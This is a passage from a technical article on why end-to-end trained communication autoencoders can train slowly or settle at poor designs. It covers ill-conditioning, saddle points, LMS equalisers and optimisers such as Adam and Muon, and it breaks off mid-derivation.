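# Limits of end-to-end learning for communication systems: slow training and poor local optima

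## What does it mean to train a transmitter and a receiver as one system?

A transmitter turns a message into a signal, a channel (such as radio spectrum, an optical fibre or a telephone wire) distorts the signal, and a receiver estimates the original message. Engineers have traditionally designed transmitters and receivers by hand from a mathematical model of the channel. Since about 2016, researchers have also tried end-to-end learning, in which the transmitter and receiver are neural networks joined by a real or simulated channel. They adjust the parameters of both networks together to reduce a single measure of error at the receiver. The method works well on small problems, but on larger ones training can take very long or stop at a design worse than a textbook one, and the possible reasons are easy to confuse.

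### The conventional chain

A conventional link is a sequence of blocks. In the transmitter, a source encoder compresses the data by removing redundancy. A channel encoder then adds controlled redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors, and a modulator maps the coded bits onto signal values that the hardware can send. The receiver first estimates what the channel did to the signal (channel estimation), usually with the help of known pilot symbols, and undoes it as far as possible (equalisation). It then converts the signal values back into bits, or into probabilities for bits, and a channel decoder and a source decoder undo the channel coding and the compression.

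The simplest model of the channel adds noise and does nothing else. If the transmitter sends the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the receiver gets

$$y_i = x_i + w_i,$$

where each $w_i$ is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. This is the additive white Gaussian noise channel, or AWGN. Radio links also suffer from fading, random variation over time in how strongly the channel passes the signal, which multiplies $x_i$ by a changing factor $h$. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the average power of the signal divided by that of the noise. Engineers quote it in decibels: 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times.

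Each number the transmitter sends is a symbol, which in radio is usually complex because a radio wave has both an amplitude and a phase. The block length $n$ is the number of symbols the transmitter uses for one message, and if the message has $k$ bits, the code rate is $R = k/n$ bits per symbol. The constellation is the set of signal points the transmitter can send, one for each message. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two points, $+1$ and $-1$, and 16-QAM has sixteen, on a square grid in the complex plane. The bit error rate (BER) and block error rate (BLER) are the fractions of bits and of whole blocks that the receiver gets wrong. Both fall as the SNR rises, so engineers usually compare two designs by the difference, in decibels, between the SNRs they need to reach the same error rate.

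Blocks make such a system manageable because different teams or companies can design, test and replace them separately, as long as they agree on the interfaces. Theory also supports the most important division, between source and channel. By the source/channel separation theorem, as Gallager states it in the standard textbook *Principles of Digital Communication*, any source that can be sent over a channel at all can be sent with a stream of bits as the interface. Ye, Li and Juang (2026), who advocate learning, still call modular design "indispensable for tractability and interoperability" in *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications*.

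### Why the best blocks need not make the best system

Shannon's theorem holds in the limit of very long blocks, but real messages are finite. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) gives bounds showing that at finite lengths, designing the two codes jointly has a considerable advantage over designing them separately. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) explains this advantage in terms of two quantities that vary randomly: the number of bits a piece of data needs and the amount of information the channel delivers. A joint design succeeds whenever the channel delivers more information than the data need. A separate design fixes the number of bits passed between the two codes in advance, so it succeeds only if the data fit into that number and the channel delivers it.

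Separating coding from modulation causes a similar loss, which matters more here because most learned systems take compressed bits as given and merge only the later blocks. *Trainable Communication Systems* (Cammerer, Ait Aoudia and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical mismatch, in which a designer picks a constellation that keeps whole symbols from being confused, then pairs it with a standard decoder that treats each bit separately. The designer must then decide which bit pattern goes with which point. Sixteen points allow 16!, or about 21 trillion, assignments, and even the best may perform worse than a constellation designed for bitwise decoding from the start. Cammerer and colleagues trained the points and their labels together over an AWGN channel, using a standard Wi-Fi code. The gain over conventional constellations rose from 0.3 dB at 3 bits per symbol to 0.8 dB at 8 bits.

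Designing the transmitter and receiver jointly by hand is an old idea. O'Shea and Hoydis (2017) note in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* that past attempts achieved gains, but with "unwieldy and computationally complex" systems. They expected no significant improvement from neural networks where mathematical models capture the real effects well. They hoped for gains where the models are poor or the best scheme is unknown.

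### The communication autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle stage. Usually the middle stage is small, so the network learns to compress. O'Shea and Hoydis put a noisy channel in the middle instead, so the network has to learn to add redundancy that protects the input from noise.

In the paper's (7,4) example, the transmitter sends $k=4$ message bits over $n=7$ uses of the channel, so there are $M = 2^4 = 16$ possible messages.

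1. The input is a one-hot vector: sixteen entries, all zero except a 1 in the position of the message $s$.
2. The transmitter network, two layers of weights, turns this vector into seven numbers.
3. A normalisation step rescales the seven numbers so that their squares add up to 7, an average energy of 1 per symbol. Without it, training could beat the noise simply by raising the power without limit.
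4. The channel layer adds fresh Gaussian noise. It has nothing to train.
5. The receiver network, again two layers, turns the seven noisy numbers into sixteen scores $z_1,\dots,z_{16}$. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and the receiver picks the most probable message.

The whole thing has 791 trainable parameters, which is tiny.

What one would like to minimise is the BLER. But an error count changes in jumps, so its slope gives no guidance on which way to move the parameters. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigned to the message actually sent. Write $f$ for the transmitter with parameters $\theta_T$ and $g$ for the receiver with parameters $\theta_R$. Averaged over messages and noise, the loss is

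$$L(\theta_T,\theta_R) = \mathbb{E}_{s,w}\big[-\log p_s\big], \qquad p = g_{\theta_R}\big(f_{\theta_T}(s) + w\big).$$

A receiver that has learned nothing gives each of the sixteen messages probability 1/16 and has a loss of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. If it gives the right message a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it makes a confident mistake and gives the right message only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Cammerer and colleagues point out that, if the receiver network is large enough, minimising this loss amounts to maximising the mutual information between the channel's input and output.

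### How the error reaches the transmitter

Training needs the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. For one message and one draw of noise, write $\ell = -\log p_s$ and $\mathbf{1}_s$ for the one-hot vector. The slope of $\ell$ with respect to the scores $z$ is just $p - \mathbf{1}_s$, the receiver's probabilities minus the correct answer. The chain rule of calculus gives the receiver's gradient in one more step:

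$$\nabla_{\theta_R}\ell = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_R}\right)^{\!\top}(p - \mathbf{1}_s).$$

The transmitter sits further back, and its gradient is a longer product:

$$\nabla_{\theta_T}\ell = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_T}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right)^{\!\top}(p - \mathbf{1}_s).$$

From right to left, the product starts with the error at the receiver's output. The next three factors describe how the scores change with the received signal, how the received signal changes with the sent signal, and how the sent signal changes with the transmitter's parameters. All the error information used to train the transmitter therefore passes back through the receiver and then the channel.

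For AWGN, the channel factor $\partial y/\partial x$ is the identity matrix and drops out of the gradient. With fading it is $h$, so a weak channel also weakens the gradient. Nobody has a formula for this factor on a physical radio link, so Ait Aoudia and Hoydis (2018), in *End-to-End Learning of Communications Systems Without a Channel Model*, devised a way to train the transmitter from measured losses alone.

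The receiver factor $\partial z/\partial y$ is zero if the receiver's scores do not yet depend on the signal, and the transmitter then gets no correction, however bad its signals are. The receiver, in turn, cannot learn to tell messages apart if the transmitter sends nearly the same signal for all of them.

### Going downhill

Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small distance against the gradient:

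$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \tilde{L}(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $\tilde L$ is the loss averaged over a small random batch of messages, which estimates the true loss with little compute. Training becomes unstable if the step is too large and slow if it is too small. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems*, a tutorial review (Elfikky, Rezki and colleagues, 2026), gives 32 to 256 messages per batch and learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 as practical settings.

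Whether this procedure finds the best parameters depends on the shape of the loss. A local optimum is a point that no small change improves, and the global optimum is the best point anywhere. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and in that case every local optimum is also global. A non-convex loss can have poor local optima, where the loss is clearly worse than the best achievable. It can also have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

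Communication autoencoders are non-convex even at the smallest size. Let the message be $+1$ or $-1$. The transmitter multiplies it by a number $a$, which a power limit keeps between $-1$ and $1$. The channel adds noise, and the receiver multiplies what arrives by a number $b$ and treats the result as the log-odds that the message was $+1$. The loss works out as

$$L(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-b(a+w)}\big)\big].$$

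With noise variance 0.25, the loss is about 0.34 at $a=b=1$ and the same at $a=b=-1$, because the transmitter's and receiver's sign flips cancel. Halfway between these settings, at $a=b=0$, the system transmits nothing and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is higher than at either working setting, so the loss is not convex. The midpoint is a saddle point, because the gradient there is zero, but raising $a$ and $b$ together lowers the loss while moving them in opposite directions raises it. A training run that starts very near this point moves away slowly, since each side's gradient is roughly proportional to the other side's parameter, which is still close to zero.

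This toy system is too small to have a poor local optimum. It has two equally good global optima, both at full power, one at $a=1$, $b=8$ and the other at $a=-1$, $b=-8$. Larger systems have more of these equivalent optima, because performance stays the same if the transmitter swaps the signals of two messages or, over AWGN, rotates the whole constellation, as long as the receiver changes to match. O'Shea and Hoydis trained a system with 2 bits and 2 channel uses, and it quickly converged to the classical four-point square constellation at an arbitrary angle. So if two training runs end at different solutions, that is not evidence that either has failed.

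A flat loss curve is also not evidence of success. NVIDIA's *End-to-end Learning with Autoencoders*, a tutorial for its link-simulation library Sionna, includes the log of a run with 64 signal points over AWGN. The loss per bit starts at 0.69, the value for random guessing, and falls to 0.31 after 200 steps. From step 1,000 to step 10,000 it fluctuates between 0.278 and 0.294. This plateau may well be close to the best possible loss, because noise makes some bits unrecoverable and the run started from a good conventional constellation. But a run stuck at a poor design, or moving slowly through a nearly flat region of the loss, could produce a curve of the same shape.

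### The result that raised hopes

A well-known alternative to the (7,4) system is the Hamming code, which adds three check bits to four message bits so that any two of its sixteen codewords differ in at least three positions. This minimum distance of three lets a receiver correct any single flipped bit. A simple receiver rounds each received value to $+1$ or $-1$ before correcting errors. The maximum likelihood decoder instead compares the unrounded values with all sixteen codewords and picks the likeliest, and no other decoder for that code can do better.

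O'Shea and Hoydis trained their 791 parameters at a single noise level, where noise would flip the sign of a BPSK symbol slightly less than 1% of the time. They then measured the BLER across a range of SNRs. The learned pair matched the Hamming code with maximum likelihood decoding, without being given any coding theory. *Joint Coding and Modulation in the Ultra-Short Blocklength Regime* (2020) reports learned codes that outperform Hamming codes with BPSK and maximum likelihood decoding. This is possible because a trained transmitter can send values other than $\pm 1$.

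Matching a textbook code on a textbook channel has no practical use in itself, but it raised hopes because the same method works with other channels. Replacing the channel layer and retraining produces a design even for a case that theory has not solved. O'Shea and Hoydis tried this with two transmitter-receiver pairs that interfere with each other, for which the best scheme is a long-standing open problem. With 4 bits per message over 4 complex channel uses, the trained systems beat a scheme in which the pairs take turns by about 0.7 dB at a BLER of one in a thousand. With 8 bits, the gain was about 1 dB.

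The same paper contains the first evidence of two problems. A one-hot input needs an entry for every message, so the network grows from 791 parameters at (7,4) to 135,944 at (8,8). At 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ messages, far too many to train on each one even once. The second problem is that gradient descent can miss good solutions. A transmitter with one layer of weights can represent any table of sixteen signals, including the best one, yet training found better solutions with two layers. O'Shea and Hoydis guessed that the additional parameters turn some poor local optima into saddle points, from which descent can escape, but they did not test this.

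Ninkovic and Vukobratovic (2025), in *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training*, found a similar problem on a channel that flips bits at random. Their best (7,4) system learned a code with the same distances between codewords as the Hamming code. Other runs of the same program produced codes with a minimum distance of 2 and slightly more errors. They attribute the difference to initialisation and the course of training. So even with only sixteen messages, where the best code has been known for decades, whether training finds it can depend on the starting point.

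*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes the dangers of end-to-end learning for neural networks in general, with experiments in which small modules that train easily alone fail when stacked. Glasmachers writes that gradient descent is prone to "slow convergence on ill-conditioned problems" and to "possibly poor local optima". An ill-conditioned loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. Saddle points and uninformative gradients, in which random error swamps the useful part, can also delay training. Training for longer may overcome ill-conditioning but not a poor local optimum, for which restarting from different initial weights might work better. When a jointly trained transmitter and receiver learn slowly or settle on a poor design, which of these four problems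 is the cause, and what can the designer do about it?

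## Why is gradient descent slow on ill-conditioned problems?

Ill-conditioning can make gradient descent take millions of steps even if the loss has a single minimum and no saddle points, and the gradient is exact. Its effect is therefore the easiest of the four causes to calculate.

### The rate on a quadratic loss

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss is nearly quadratic, so the standard calculation uses

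$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2.$$

The minimum is at $w=0$, and the positive number $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. Any quadratic bowl takes this form once the axes line up with it. The $\lambda_i$ are then the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The slope in direction $i$ is $\lambda_i w_i$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies each coordinate by its own factor:

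$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda_i)\,w_i.$$

All directions share one step size. In the steepest direction the error shrinks only if $\eta < 2/\lambda_{\max}$, because with a larger step each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The same limit applies in the flattest direction, where the factor $1-\eta\lambda_{\min}$ may then be barely below 1. As Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024) show in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, the best compromise is $\eta = 2/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})$. The error in both extreme directions then shrinks per step by the factor

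$$\frac{K-1}{K+1}, \qquad K = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $K$ is the condition number. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes $\ln 100 / \ln\frac{K+1}{K-1}$ steps. For large $K$ the lower logarithm is close to $2/K$, so the answer is about $2.3K$: 23 steps at $K=10$, 230 at $K=100$ and 23,000 at $K=10{,}000$.

This is a worst case for the parameters, and the loss can be affected much less. Direction $i$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i w_i^2$ to the loss, so at $K=10{,}000$ an error in the flattest direction adds a ten-thousandth as much as an equal error in the steepest. If the solution needs only small adjustments in the flat directions, slow progress there has little effect on the loss.

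Directions with exactly zero curvature would make $K$ infinite. Zhao and colleagues leave them out of $K$, since gradient descent does not move along them. On an AWGN channel, rotating the constellation and receiver together is one such direction.

### Two subcarriers

Many radio systems split their band into narrow frequency ranges called subcarriers, each with its own channel gain $h$. Suppose the transmitter multiplies a number by $p$, the channel multiplies it by $h$, and the receiver multiplies it by $q$. The number arrives intact if $hpq=1$, so without noise or a power limit, a natural loss is $(hpq-1)^2$. Now suppose there are two subcarriers, a strong one with $h=1$ and a weak one with $h=0.01$, each with its own $p$ and $q$, and the total loss is the sum of their losses.

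We first fix both transmit gains at $p=1$ and train only the receiver. The curvature with respect to $q$ is $2h^2$, which is 2 on the strong subcarrier and 0.0002 on the weak one. The channel gains differ by a factor of 100, but the curvature is proportional to their squares, so the condition number is $K=10{,}000$ and training takes about 23,000 steps.

Now train $p$ and $q$ together. Any pair with $pq=1/h$ is a solution, and the Hessian there is

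$$H = 2h\begin{pmatrix} q/p & 1 \\ 1 & p/q \end{pmatrix}.$$

One eigenvalue is zero, because raising $p$ and lowering $q$ to match leaves the loss unchanged. The other is $2h(q/p+p/q)$, which equals $4h$ at the balanced solution $p=q$. The curvatures are therefore 4 and 0.04, $K$ is 100, and 230 steps are enough once training is close to that solution. The improvement comes from the transmitter, because the weak subcarrier has $p=10$ at the balanced solution, so a small change in $q$ moves the output ten times as far as it did with $p=1$. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) derives blocks of the same two-by-two form for a linear autoencoder with a narrow middle stage.

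The value of $K$ depends on which solution training approaches. For the weak subcarrier, the solution $p=1$, $q=100$ has a curvature of about 2, close to that of the strong subcarrier. For the strong subcarrier, the solution $p=10$, $q=0.1$ has a curvature of 200, which would limit the step size for all other parameters to below 0.01. Gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves $p^2-q^2$, so runs that start with small gains end with $p$ and $q$ nearly equal in magnitude.

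But small gains also put the start near the saddle point at $p=q=0$, where the Hessian has eigenvalues $+2h$ and $-2h$. When $p$ and $q$ are equal and small, each step multiplies both by $1+2h\eta$, which for $\eta=0.25$ is 1.5 on the strong subcarrier and 1.005 on the weak one. If all gains start at 0.01, the strong subcarrier comes within 1% of $hpq=1$ after 14 steps, while the weak one needs about 1,840. After 1,000 steps, the weak subcarrier's loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.96. Starting ten times closer to zero adds about 460 steps for the weak subcarrier and about 6 for the strong one.

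| Training | Curvature at $h=1$ | Curvature at $h=0.01$ | Ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ alone, $p=1$ | 2 | 0.0002 | 10,000 | about 23,000 steps to cut the error a hundredfold |
| $p$ and $q$, near balance | 4 | 0.04 | 100 | about 230 steps |
| $p$ and $q$, near zero | −2 | −0.02 | 100 | the weak subcarrier leaves the saddle 100 times more slowly |

Joint training is therefore not always worse conditioned than training one side. Here it is better conditioned near the solution and needs less than a tenth as many steps, even though the saddle point adds a plateau early in training.

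The example leaves out the power limit and noise of a real link. A power limit could rule out the balanced solution, in which the weak subcarrier uses a hundred times the transmit power of the strong one. For a random input of average power 1 and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the curvature with respect to $q$ becomes $2(h^2+\sigma^2)$ when $p=1$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, $K$ drops from 10,000 to 100. The best $q$ on the weak subcarrier drops from 100 to about 1, since inverting the channel would mostly amplify noise. The problem becomes easier because the receiver no longer has to learn that inversion.

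### Why a chain can multiply condition numbers

When a system's output is linear in its parameters and the loss is the squared error, the Hessian is proportional to $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The Hessian's condition number is therefore the square of the ratio of $J$'s largest to smallest singular value (the most and the least that $J$ stretches any direction). This is why a hundredfold spread in channel gain gave $K=10{,}000$.

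In a chain of modules, $J$ contains a product of matrices. If two stages in a row each pass the same two components with gains 1 and 0.1, together they pass them with gains 1 and 0.01. The spread of the gains grows from 10 to 100, and $K$ for a layer behind both stages is 10,000. A third such stage would raise $K$ to a million. For neural networks in general, *Chebyshev Moment Regularization (CMR)* (2025) bounds the spread of the whole Jacobian by the product of the layers' spreads, with an extra factor for the varying slopes of each nonlinearity.

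That is only an upper limit. If the second stage instead has gains 0.1 and 1, the product is 0.1 for both components, and the chain is perfectly conditioned even though each stage alone has a spread of 10. An equaliser undoes a channel in this way. The spreads multiply when the weak directions of successive stages line up, and *P-Flow* (2026) shows a case where they do. In a generative model that applies many small transformations in sequence, the measured condition number of the whole chain grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps. The backward pass then suppresses any part of the gradient outside the dominant direction.

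Zhao and colleagues studied the Gauss-Newton matrix, the $J^\top J$ part of the Hessian, for a stack of linear layers trained jointly. Each layer's block contains the product of the layers after it, the product of the layers before it, and the covariance of the input data. A badly conditioned layer therefore hampers the training of the others, even if they are well conditioned. But the layers' contributions to the nonzero curvature add up, just as $p^2$ and $q^2$ did in the subcarrier example, so one layer can supply curvature in a direction where another has almost none. A jointly trained chain is therefore not always worse conditioned than its parts. Zhao and colleagues also show how skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can improve the conditioning.

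### Slow equalisers in telephone modems

Engineers ran into this problem in telephone modems decades before anyone trained a neural transmitter. A telephone line smears each symbol into its neighbours. To undo the smearing, the receiver multiplies its latest $N$ samples by coefficients and adds the results. The least mean square algorithm (LMS), which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, adjusts the coefficients after every symbol by taking a small step against the gradient of the squared error. LMS is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic loss with a batch size of one.

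The curvature matrix of that loss is the autocorrelation matrix of the received samples, which measures how strongly each sample resembles those shortly before it. Its eigenvalues roughly follow the power of the received signal at different frequencies, so a line that attenuates some frequencies produces some small eigenvalues. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is $K$, which engineers call the eigenvalue spread. Chen's lecture notes, *Radio Communications Networks and Systems*, give an example in which each received sample is the previous symbol plus half of the current one, with noise of variance 0.25, and the equaliser has three coefficients. The eigenvalues are 2.21, 1.5 and 0.79, a spread of 2.78. By the formula above, exact gradient descent would cut the error a hundredfold in about six steps.

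Real lines were worse, and LMS uses only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Qureshi's *Adaptive Equalization* (1985) describes a modem that sends 2,400 symbols per second and has an equaliser spanning 32 of them. On a severely distorted line, whose largest eigenvalue is twice the average, the equaliser needs more than 320 adjustments, which take more than 133 milliseconds, before any data can flow. This delay was a problem in networks where a central computer received short bursts from many modems in turn.

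Besides the eigenvalue spread, the number of coefficients also slows gradient descent with single-sample gradients, because the largest stable step shrinks as that number grows. *On the Rapid Initial Convergence of Least-Squares Equalizer Adjustment Algorithms* (1981), a Bell Labs article, reports that convergence speed depends on the number of coefficients and only "to a lesser degree" on the eigenvalue spread.

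The effect of eigenvalue spread also depends on the starting point. Flores and Widrow, in *Assesment of the efficiency of the LMS algorithm based on spectral information* (2004), compared LMS with an ideal version that first whitens its input, making all the eigenvalues equal. Both started from zero coefficients. For an equaliser with a spread of 75.4, plain LMS accumulated about 7.6 times as much excess error over training as the whitened version. When the filter instead had to imitate an unknown system, the spread was far larger, at 5,709, yet plain LMS did about twice as well as the whitened version.

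The difference comes from where the largest corrections lie. In the imitation task, they were at frequencies where the input was strong, which are the steep directions of the loss. An equaliser must amplify the frequencies that the channel weakens, so its largest corrections lie in the flattest directions, as with the receive gain of 100 on the weak subcarrier. Equalisation is therefore close to the worst case for gradient descent, and a communication autoencoder's receiver may have to learn something similar.

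### A convex problem that takes millions of steps

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an experiment that isolates conditioning. The input is a curve made of three straight pieces, given by its height at $n=100$ evenly spaced points. The output should list the change of slope at each point, which is zero except at the kinks. It can be computed exactly by taking each height, subtracting twice the previous one and adding the one before that.

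They first trained a single linear layer with $100\times100$ weights, using squared error. The problem is convex and the right matrix gives zero loss, so poor local optima and saddle points cannot interfere. Training still converged very slowly, and the output was clearly wrong at the kinks.

Converting slope changes to heights requires summing twice, which makes slow trends large and leaves rapid changes small. The received heights are therefore strong in smooth components and very weak in the sharp ones that mark a kink. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the condition number $K$ grows at least in proportion to $n^{3.5}$, which is 10 million at $n=100$ if we leave out the constant factor. They also proved that the learned matrix stays a fixed distance from the right one for at least $K/2$ steps, even if every step uses the exact gradient.

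They then replaced the matrix with a convolution, three weights that slide along the curve. This layer can still represent the exact solution, with weights $(1,-2,1)$, and it trained faster. But its condition number is still of order $n^3$, or about a million at $n=100$, again ignoring constants. Three neighbouring heights are almost equal, so their sum has a mean square of order $n^2$, while the combination that reveals a kink has a mean square of order $1/n$. Even a model with three parameters can therefore be badly conditioned.

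Finally, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues whitened the inputs by estimating the $3\times3$ correlation matrix $C$ of neighbouring heights and multiplying each input triple by $C^{-1/2}$. The condition number fell to about 1, and the number of steps no longer depended on $n$. The convolution made whitening much easier, because without it they would have had to estimate and invert a $100\times100$ matrix.

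Adding layers did not achieve the same thing. A deep autoencoder, trained end to end to compress the curve to six numbers and rebuild it, still missed the detail at the kinks. For a designer, the useful lesson is that the curvature became easy to correct only after knowledge of the problem's structure had cut the parameters from 10,000 to three.

### What momentum, Adam and Muon change

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so progress in a consistent direction builds up while oscillations cancel. On a quadratic loss, with the best settings, it replaces $K$ by $\sqrt K$ in the convergence rate. Receiver-only training in the subcarrier example would then take a few hundred steps instead of 23,000. However, the best settings depend on the largest and smallest curvature, which a designer seldom knows, and convergence still slows as $K$ grows.

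Preconditioning removes the dependence on the condition number by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $P$ before each step. If $P$ is the inverse of the Hessian, gradient descent reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. Qureshi describes the same idea for equalisers, and whitening the input has the same effect. For a million parameters, however, $P$ would have a trillion entries, so practical methods use approximations that need less memory and computation.

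Adam, the usual default optimizer in deep learning, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, which amounts to using a diagonal $P$. This works well when steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters, as in the subcarrier example, where each subcarrier has its own $q$. Training can still be slow there, because every step in the simplest version of Adam has the same length, and the weak subcarrier's $q$ must reach 100 while the strong one's must reach only 1. With a step of 0.01, the weak subcarrier's $q$ needs about 10,000 steps, unless training starts with larger steps and then shrinks them.

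In a neural network, steep and flat directions usually involve many weights at once, so a diagonal correction cannot separate them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*, studied this by finding a matrix $U$ such that $UU^\top$ equals a given matrix. This is the matrix version of the balanced subcarrier, with the same factor on both sides. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $K$, which here is the ratio of the given matrix's largest to smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For Adam without momentum, Ma and colleagues proved that some cases need at least $(K-1)/4$ steps, or about 2,500 at $K=10{,}000$, even when starting near the solution.

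Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets all the singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to roughly 1, so every direction the gradient contains gets a step of equal length, whether or not it lines up with individual weights. On the same problem, Ma and colleagues proved that a simplified Muon, without momentum, needs a number of steps that does not depend on $K$. When $U$ has at least as many columns as rows, their bound gives 14 steps to bring the error down to 1% of the largest eigenvalue. This is a somewhat lenient measure, but even to recover the smallest eigenvalue to within 1% at $K=10{,}000$, the same bound gives 32 steps, still far fewer than 2,500.

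The theorem requires step sizes that shrink geometrically. A Muon step has a fixed length whatever the size of the gradient, so with a constant step size the parameters eventually jump back and forth across the minimum. *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (Gonon, Muşat and Boumal, 2026) proved that for almost all starting points, exact Muon with constant steps never gets arbitrarily close to the minimum, even on the simplest quadratic. In *MALT* (2026), a version of Muon on a matrix regression problem became much slower as $K$ rose from 10 to 10,000 under one step-size rule, but it was much less sensitive to $K$ with geometrically shrinking steps.

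Gonon and colleagues also tested whether a large $K$ predicts that Muon will beat gradient descent. They built seven families of quadratic problems, all with $K=10{,}000$ but with the curvatures between the extremes spread out differently, and ran both methods for 500 steps from 100 random starts, each with its best learning rate. Muon reached the lower loss in three families and gradient descent in the other four, and within each family the same method won from all 100 starts. Muon made similar progress in all seven families, while gradient descent's progress varied widely. So $K$ alone is a poor guide to speed over a limited number of steps.

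Muon did best on problems with many small curvatures and a few large ones. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found this pattern in neural networks, where most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few large ones were separate from the rest. This pattern is a reason to expect Muon to help on real networks, though Gonon and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the similarity.

None of these methods changes the points where training can stop. If $P$ is invertible, $P\nabla L$ is zero exactly where $\nabla L$ is zero, so a poor local optimum of the loss remains one. The exception is when the optimiser also shrinks the weights at each step, as Muon often does. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) shows that Muon without momentum then takes exactly a preconditioned gradient step on the loss plus a changing penalty on large weights.

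A preconditioner also cannot add information to the gradient. Whitening the subcarrier problem multiplies the weak subcarrier's gradient, including its random error, by 10,000 relative to the strong subcarrier's. This is harmless when gradients are exact, but with small batches and a noisy channel, training may still be slow because the step size must be reduced to control the amplified error.

### Has anyone measured the curvature of a communication autoencoder?

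There appears to be no published condition number for a communication autoencoder. The nearest measurement in wireless communication is in *AirNet* (2021), which studies sending the weights of an image classifier over a noisy channel. It used the Hessian to find the layers where errors do the most damage, and found that adding noise during training made the layers much less sensitive. But it measured the sensitivity of each layer in an image classifier, not the ratio of largest to smallest curvature in a communication autoencoder.

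Ait Aoudia and Hoydis provide indirect evidence. Their method, which trains the receiver and the transmitter in turns, learned more slowly than joint training on an AWGN channel and faster on Rayleigh block fading, where the channel gain is random but constant within a block. This fits the subcarrier example, in which the better choice depends on the channel. However, they compared only speed, and the two methods also estimate the transmitter's gradient differently, so the results do not show that curvature was the reason.

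*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) reports condition numbers between about $10^6$ and $2\times10^{10}$ for three networks that model molecules and proteins, after 500 training steps. Each measurement covers only part of the network, between 1,500 and 33,000 parameters, and depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue, which is hard to compute reliably. At $K=10^9$ the formula would give more than two billion steps. Networks train in far fewer, presumably because most of the flat directions matter little to the loss.

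Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the Hessian eigenvalues for linear networks of any width and depth. For classification with squared error, they found that the largest curvature at the solution is directly related to the share of examples in the most common class. A communication autoencoder is a classifier whose classes are the messages. If all $M$ messages are equally likely, that share is $1/M$, so the largest curvature may fall as the message set grows. The result does not cover how fast the smallest curvature falls, and it may not carry over to communication autoencoders, which normally use cross-entropy and nonlinear layers.

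Ill-conditioning can be measured directly on small systems. The (7,4) autoencoder of O'Shea and Hoydis has 791 parameters, so its Hessian has about 626,000 entries, and a laptop can compute and diagonalise it in seconds. Repeating this at several noise levels and block lengths, for the receiver alone and for the transmitter and receiver together, would show how much of the slow training is due to ill-conditioning.

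## Why can a chain of modules fail to train when each module trains easily?

Ill-conditioning can slow down a single module, but some chains of modules barely train even though each module learns its own task quickly. Two papers from 2017 report such failures. Glasmachers attributes them partly to poor local optima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule out poor local optima in their own experiment and blame gradients that carry almost no information about the target. The difference matters to a designer because restarting from new weights may help a run stuck in a poor local optimum, but is unlikely to help if the gradient is uninformative at almost every starting point.

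### Stacking a small module

Glasmachers began with a module that has to reproduce its input, a one-hot vector of ten entries. The module passes the vector through four sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and turns the result into ten probabilities with a softmax. It has 94 weights and resembles a communication autoencoder with ten messages and no channel. The module learns reliably when trained on its own.

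He then stacked several modules, each receiving the previous one's output, and trained the whole stack with one cross-entropy loss at the end. The last module still had to output the number that had entered the first. The training set contained all ten possible inputs, and a run ended when the stack got every one right. Over ten runs at each length, the number of passes through the data grew roughly tenfold with each added module, up to four modules. With five modules, 470 weights in all, 8 of 10 runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations. When the modules shared one set of weights, the number of passes grew similarly and was even higher.

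A chain of plain gains produces the same kind of growth. Suppose we extend the two gains $p$ and $q$ of the subcarrier example to $N$ gains, leave out the noise, and require their product to equal 1. The loss is $(p_1p_2\cdots p_N-1)^2$, and its slope with respect to the first gain is

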